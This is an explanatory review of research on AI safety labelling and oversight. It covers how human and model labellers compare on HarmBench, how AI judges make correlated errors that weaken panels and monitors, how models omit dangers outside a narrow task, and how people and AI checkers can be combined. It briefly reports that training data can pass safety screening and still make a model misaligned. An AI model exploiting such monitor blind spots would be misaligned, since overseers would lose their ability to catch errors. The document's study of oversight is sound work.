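To compare people with models, Berlin and Swanda used 392 conversations from HarmBench. Four people labelled them with the full definitions in front of them, and so did three models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The table shows how often three of the people, and the three models, agreed unanimously on whether the user was trying to cause or obtain harm:

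| Category | Three people unanimous | Three models unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| Non-violent crime | 69.9% | 91.6% |
| Hate speech | 97.7% | 98.7% |

The human majority and the model majority gave different verdicts in 91 cases. Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 and found that people tended to make two mistakes. They chose a single category for a conversation that belonged in several, and they flagged alarming wording without checking the rest of the definition.

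Their examples of disagreement between people show both habits. One request was for a note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs. Two of the four people didn't mark it as harassment, probably because they thought of it as hate speech. Another request was for a convincing bomb threat. Two people marked it as harassment, although the threat had no identifiable target and so fell outside the definition.

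Piracy may explain much of the gap on non-violent crime. Three of the four people did not flag a question about how to download a copyrighted film for free, although the definition covers piracy, and the paper reports 100 similar cases. Those labellers probably understood the question but didn't think of piracy as a crime worth flagging. Berlin and Swanda treat such labels as mistakes because they depart from the written rules. That is reasonable if the aim is to apply the rules consistently, but it doesn't show that the models noticed a danger that people missed.

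The longer definitions also made models agree more often. On real ChatGPT conversations, replacing a one-paragraph definition of harassment with the full one reduced disagreement between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini about the user's intent from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations.

Consistent labelling is of little use if the definition has a gap. The first version of the harassment definition excluded political criticism of public figures, and on HarmBench it missed 65% of the harassment. Of the 26 conversations it missed, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. All four human labellers had marked 23 of the 26 as harassment. A later version still missed 48%. If Cisco had relied only on models that followed the first version, the models' labels might have agreed, giving Cisco no warning of the problem.

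### Models that make the same mistakes

Using models from several companies should help only if those models make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It compares the models' actual rate of agreement to the rate expected if their errors were independent.

In the simplest case, both models answer "safe" or "unsafe". If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂, independent errors would lead them to agree with probability

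*c*ₑ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂).

Goel and colleagues then calculate the similarity, *κ*, in the same way as Cohen's kappa, with *c*ₑ as the agreement expected by chance.

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of examples by chance. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree and *κ* is 1. If they share half of their mistakes, they agree 90% of the time and *κ* is 0.44. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer. On multiple-choice questions, it distinguishes models that choose the same wrong answer from models that choose different wrong answers.

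Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, since an accurate judge tends to resemble other accurate models. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rated 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

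The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this similarity. If danger labels follow the same pattern, better AI labellers will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will be less likely to catch the ones that remain. The evidence is indirect because the comparison used multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the models are now old.

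More recent studies measure how much a panel of AI judges loses when its members make similar mistakes. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they are worth about

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation among nine judges was 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a different panel of ten was worth 3.51 independent judges. Changing the model family, the style of the prompt or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

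The five AI labellers that Oesterling and colleagues tested disagreed on 10–20% of BeaverTails examples. But disagreements between labellers, human or AI, can't reveal an error that they all share, and audits like *CourtGuard* have the same limit. Even correct verdicts on individual examples may not be enough, since Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

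### Dangers outside the question

A model may also leave out a danger it can recognise, because nobody asked about it. People do this too. In one experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether a narrow task has a similar effect on language models.

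Shin wrote 64 descriptions of scans, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung. Four models received every description with three different instructions. When asked to report all significant findings, they mentioned the life-threatening one almost every time. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, they mentioned the life-threatening finding in 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. When told to report only the nodule, none of them mentioned the other finding in any case.

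The last result is simply obedience, but a request for a detailed assessment doesn't forbid a warning. GPT-4o completed the assessment in 88% of cases, and in most of those it left out the dangerous finding. It would therefore have scored well on a test of nodule assessment.

More capable models did not always do better. GPT-5 omitted the dangerous finding in every valid response to the two narrow instructions, although only nine pairs of responses remained for the detailed assessment after the researcher excluded empty ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the finding in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96%, and in 96% even when the instructions explicitly forbade mentioning other findings. Shin suggests that developers may train their models to weigh following instructions against reporting dangers differently, but did not test this.

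These results matter for AI labelling because Berlin and Swanda gave each model one category's definition at a time. This stops a model from choosing between harassment and hate speech, as people tended to do. But a model given only the harassment definition isn't asked to report a fatal drug dose in the same conversation, and an answer form with boxes for harassment leaves little room to report it. Nobody has shown how often AI safety labellers miss dangers this way.

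A second model with a broader instruction may solve much of the problem. Shin took 24 reports in which GPT-4o mini had omitted the dangerous finding, gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the original descriptions, and asked it to look for critical omissions. It found all 24, but it also raised three false alerts on 24 descriptions with no dangerous finding. At that rate, if one example in 1,000 contained a hidden hazard, reviewers would receive about 125 false alerts for every real one.

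The scenarios also made the second model's task fairly easy, because each description stated the finding in words and language models had already been able to report it. An open-ended question can prompt a model to mention a danger that it recognises and would otherwise leave out, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Language models also scored the responses, although Shin checked some of their decisions by hand.

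### Pairing people with models

If people and models have different blind spots, a developer could use both. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes this argument in response to a study that judged AI models unsafe for laboratories because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that what matters is how many hazards the person and the model both miss. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and a model notices 70%, and their errors are independent, both miss 6% (0.2 × 0.3). If the researcher is tired and notices only half, both miss 15%.

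The result depends heavily on whether the errors really are independent. Suppose a labeller and a model each miss 30% of dangerous replies. If their misses are independent, both miss 9%. If they miss exactly the same replies, both miss 30%, and the model adds nothing. In general, if the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

0.3² + *ρ* × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.09 + 0.21*ρ*,

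so a correlation of 0.4 raises it from 9% to 17.4%.

Blind spots can raise or lower this figure. Suppose 30 of 100 dangerous replies recommend a harmful dose. If neither the labeller nor the model knows the correct dose, both miss those 30. If the model knows the dose but misses 30 threats written in local slang, which the labeller understands, together they miss none. So a developer should choose the model for what it catches that people miss, even if another model is more accurate overall.

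To get the full benefit, the developer also has to treat a reply as suspect if either the person or the model flags it. This increases false alarms, just as the single-vote rule does with human labellers.

Radpour is probably right that tiredness and inattention produce errors that a model doesn't share. But a model may share errors that come from gaps in knowledge or in the policy. A model trained to match experts' verdicts, like Safety Reasoner, has been rewarded for repeating any mistake those experts made. Radpour considers correlated errors the most dangerous and gives the example of people who accept a model's wrong answer without question.

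Jain and colleagues tested one way of dividing the work between people and an AI model. Both checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The model searched the web, judged each sentence up to 50 times and gave its most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that produced that verdict. The model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using the people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

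This approach finds errors only where the model is unsure. The published percentages imply that the model made about 236 mistakes, and that about 125 of them were on sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off, so people had no chance to correct them. A blind spot is likely to produce this kind of confident mistake, so a developer should also have people check a random sample of the model's confident verdicts.

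### Tools that help people find faults

A developer can also have a model help people check each example, instead of dividing the work between them. Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of help on sentences their model was unsure about. The only kind that reliably improved people's accuracy was showing them the model's search results and the passages it had selected from web pages, without its reasoning or verdict. When the model's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help.

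Also showing people the model's reasoning and verdict helped them more when the model was right, raising their accuracy to 86%, but when it was wrong they did significantly worse than people working alone. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Adding the model's stated confidence, which might have warned people to be careful, did not solve the problem.

The benefit of showing evidence also disappeared with practice. In a later round, people working alone judged 82.7% of the full set correctly, up from 75.1%, and seeing the model's full analysis, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A labelling team would need to retest its tools as its labellers improve.

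Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that simple help made little overall difference when people checked a model's answers. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. In the first study, some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave them no advantage overall. In the second, people searched the web to check the model's answers, and some also received research guidance that the model had written. With or without this guidance, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

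Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. They concluded that the people had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked, rather than detecting flaws in its answers. As models learn more, ordinary labellers will have less of this knowledge to contribute. Specialists and people with local or personal experience may keep the advantage longer.

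Other tools point people to specific faults. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, a 2024 model that criticised other models' answers, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. *ExCritique* (2026) describes a visual tool for examining large numbers of AI-generated explanations and the automatic scores meant to measure their quality. In a controlled study with a short time limit, people found more problematic explanations with this tool than with a simpler one. The tool doesn't write the criticism for them, so it may be less likely to steer them towards one model's opinion.

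People who share a critique could also make more similar errors. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a scientific paper using the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper and four raters are too few to show that the critique caused the difference. The risk is that if every labeller relies on a critique that overlooks a danger, their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

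One precaution is to have people decide before they see any advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced people's reliance on wrong answers from an AI. A labelling team could record each person's first label, show them the critique and then record any change. The first labels would preserve disagreements between people, and the changes would show which dangers the critique helped them notice and where it might have misled them.
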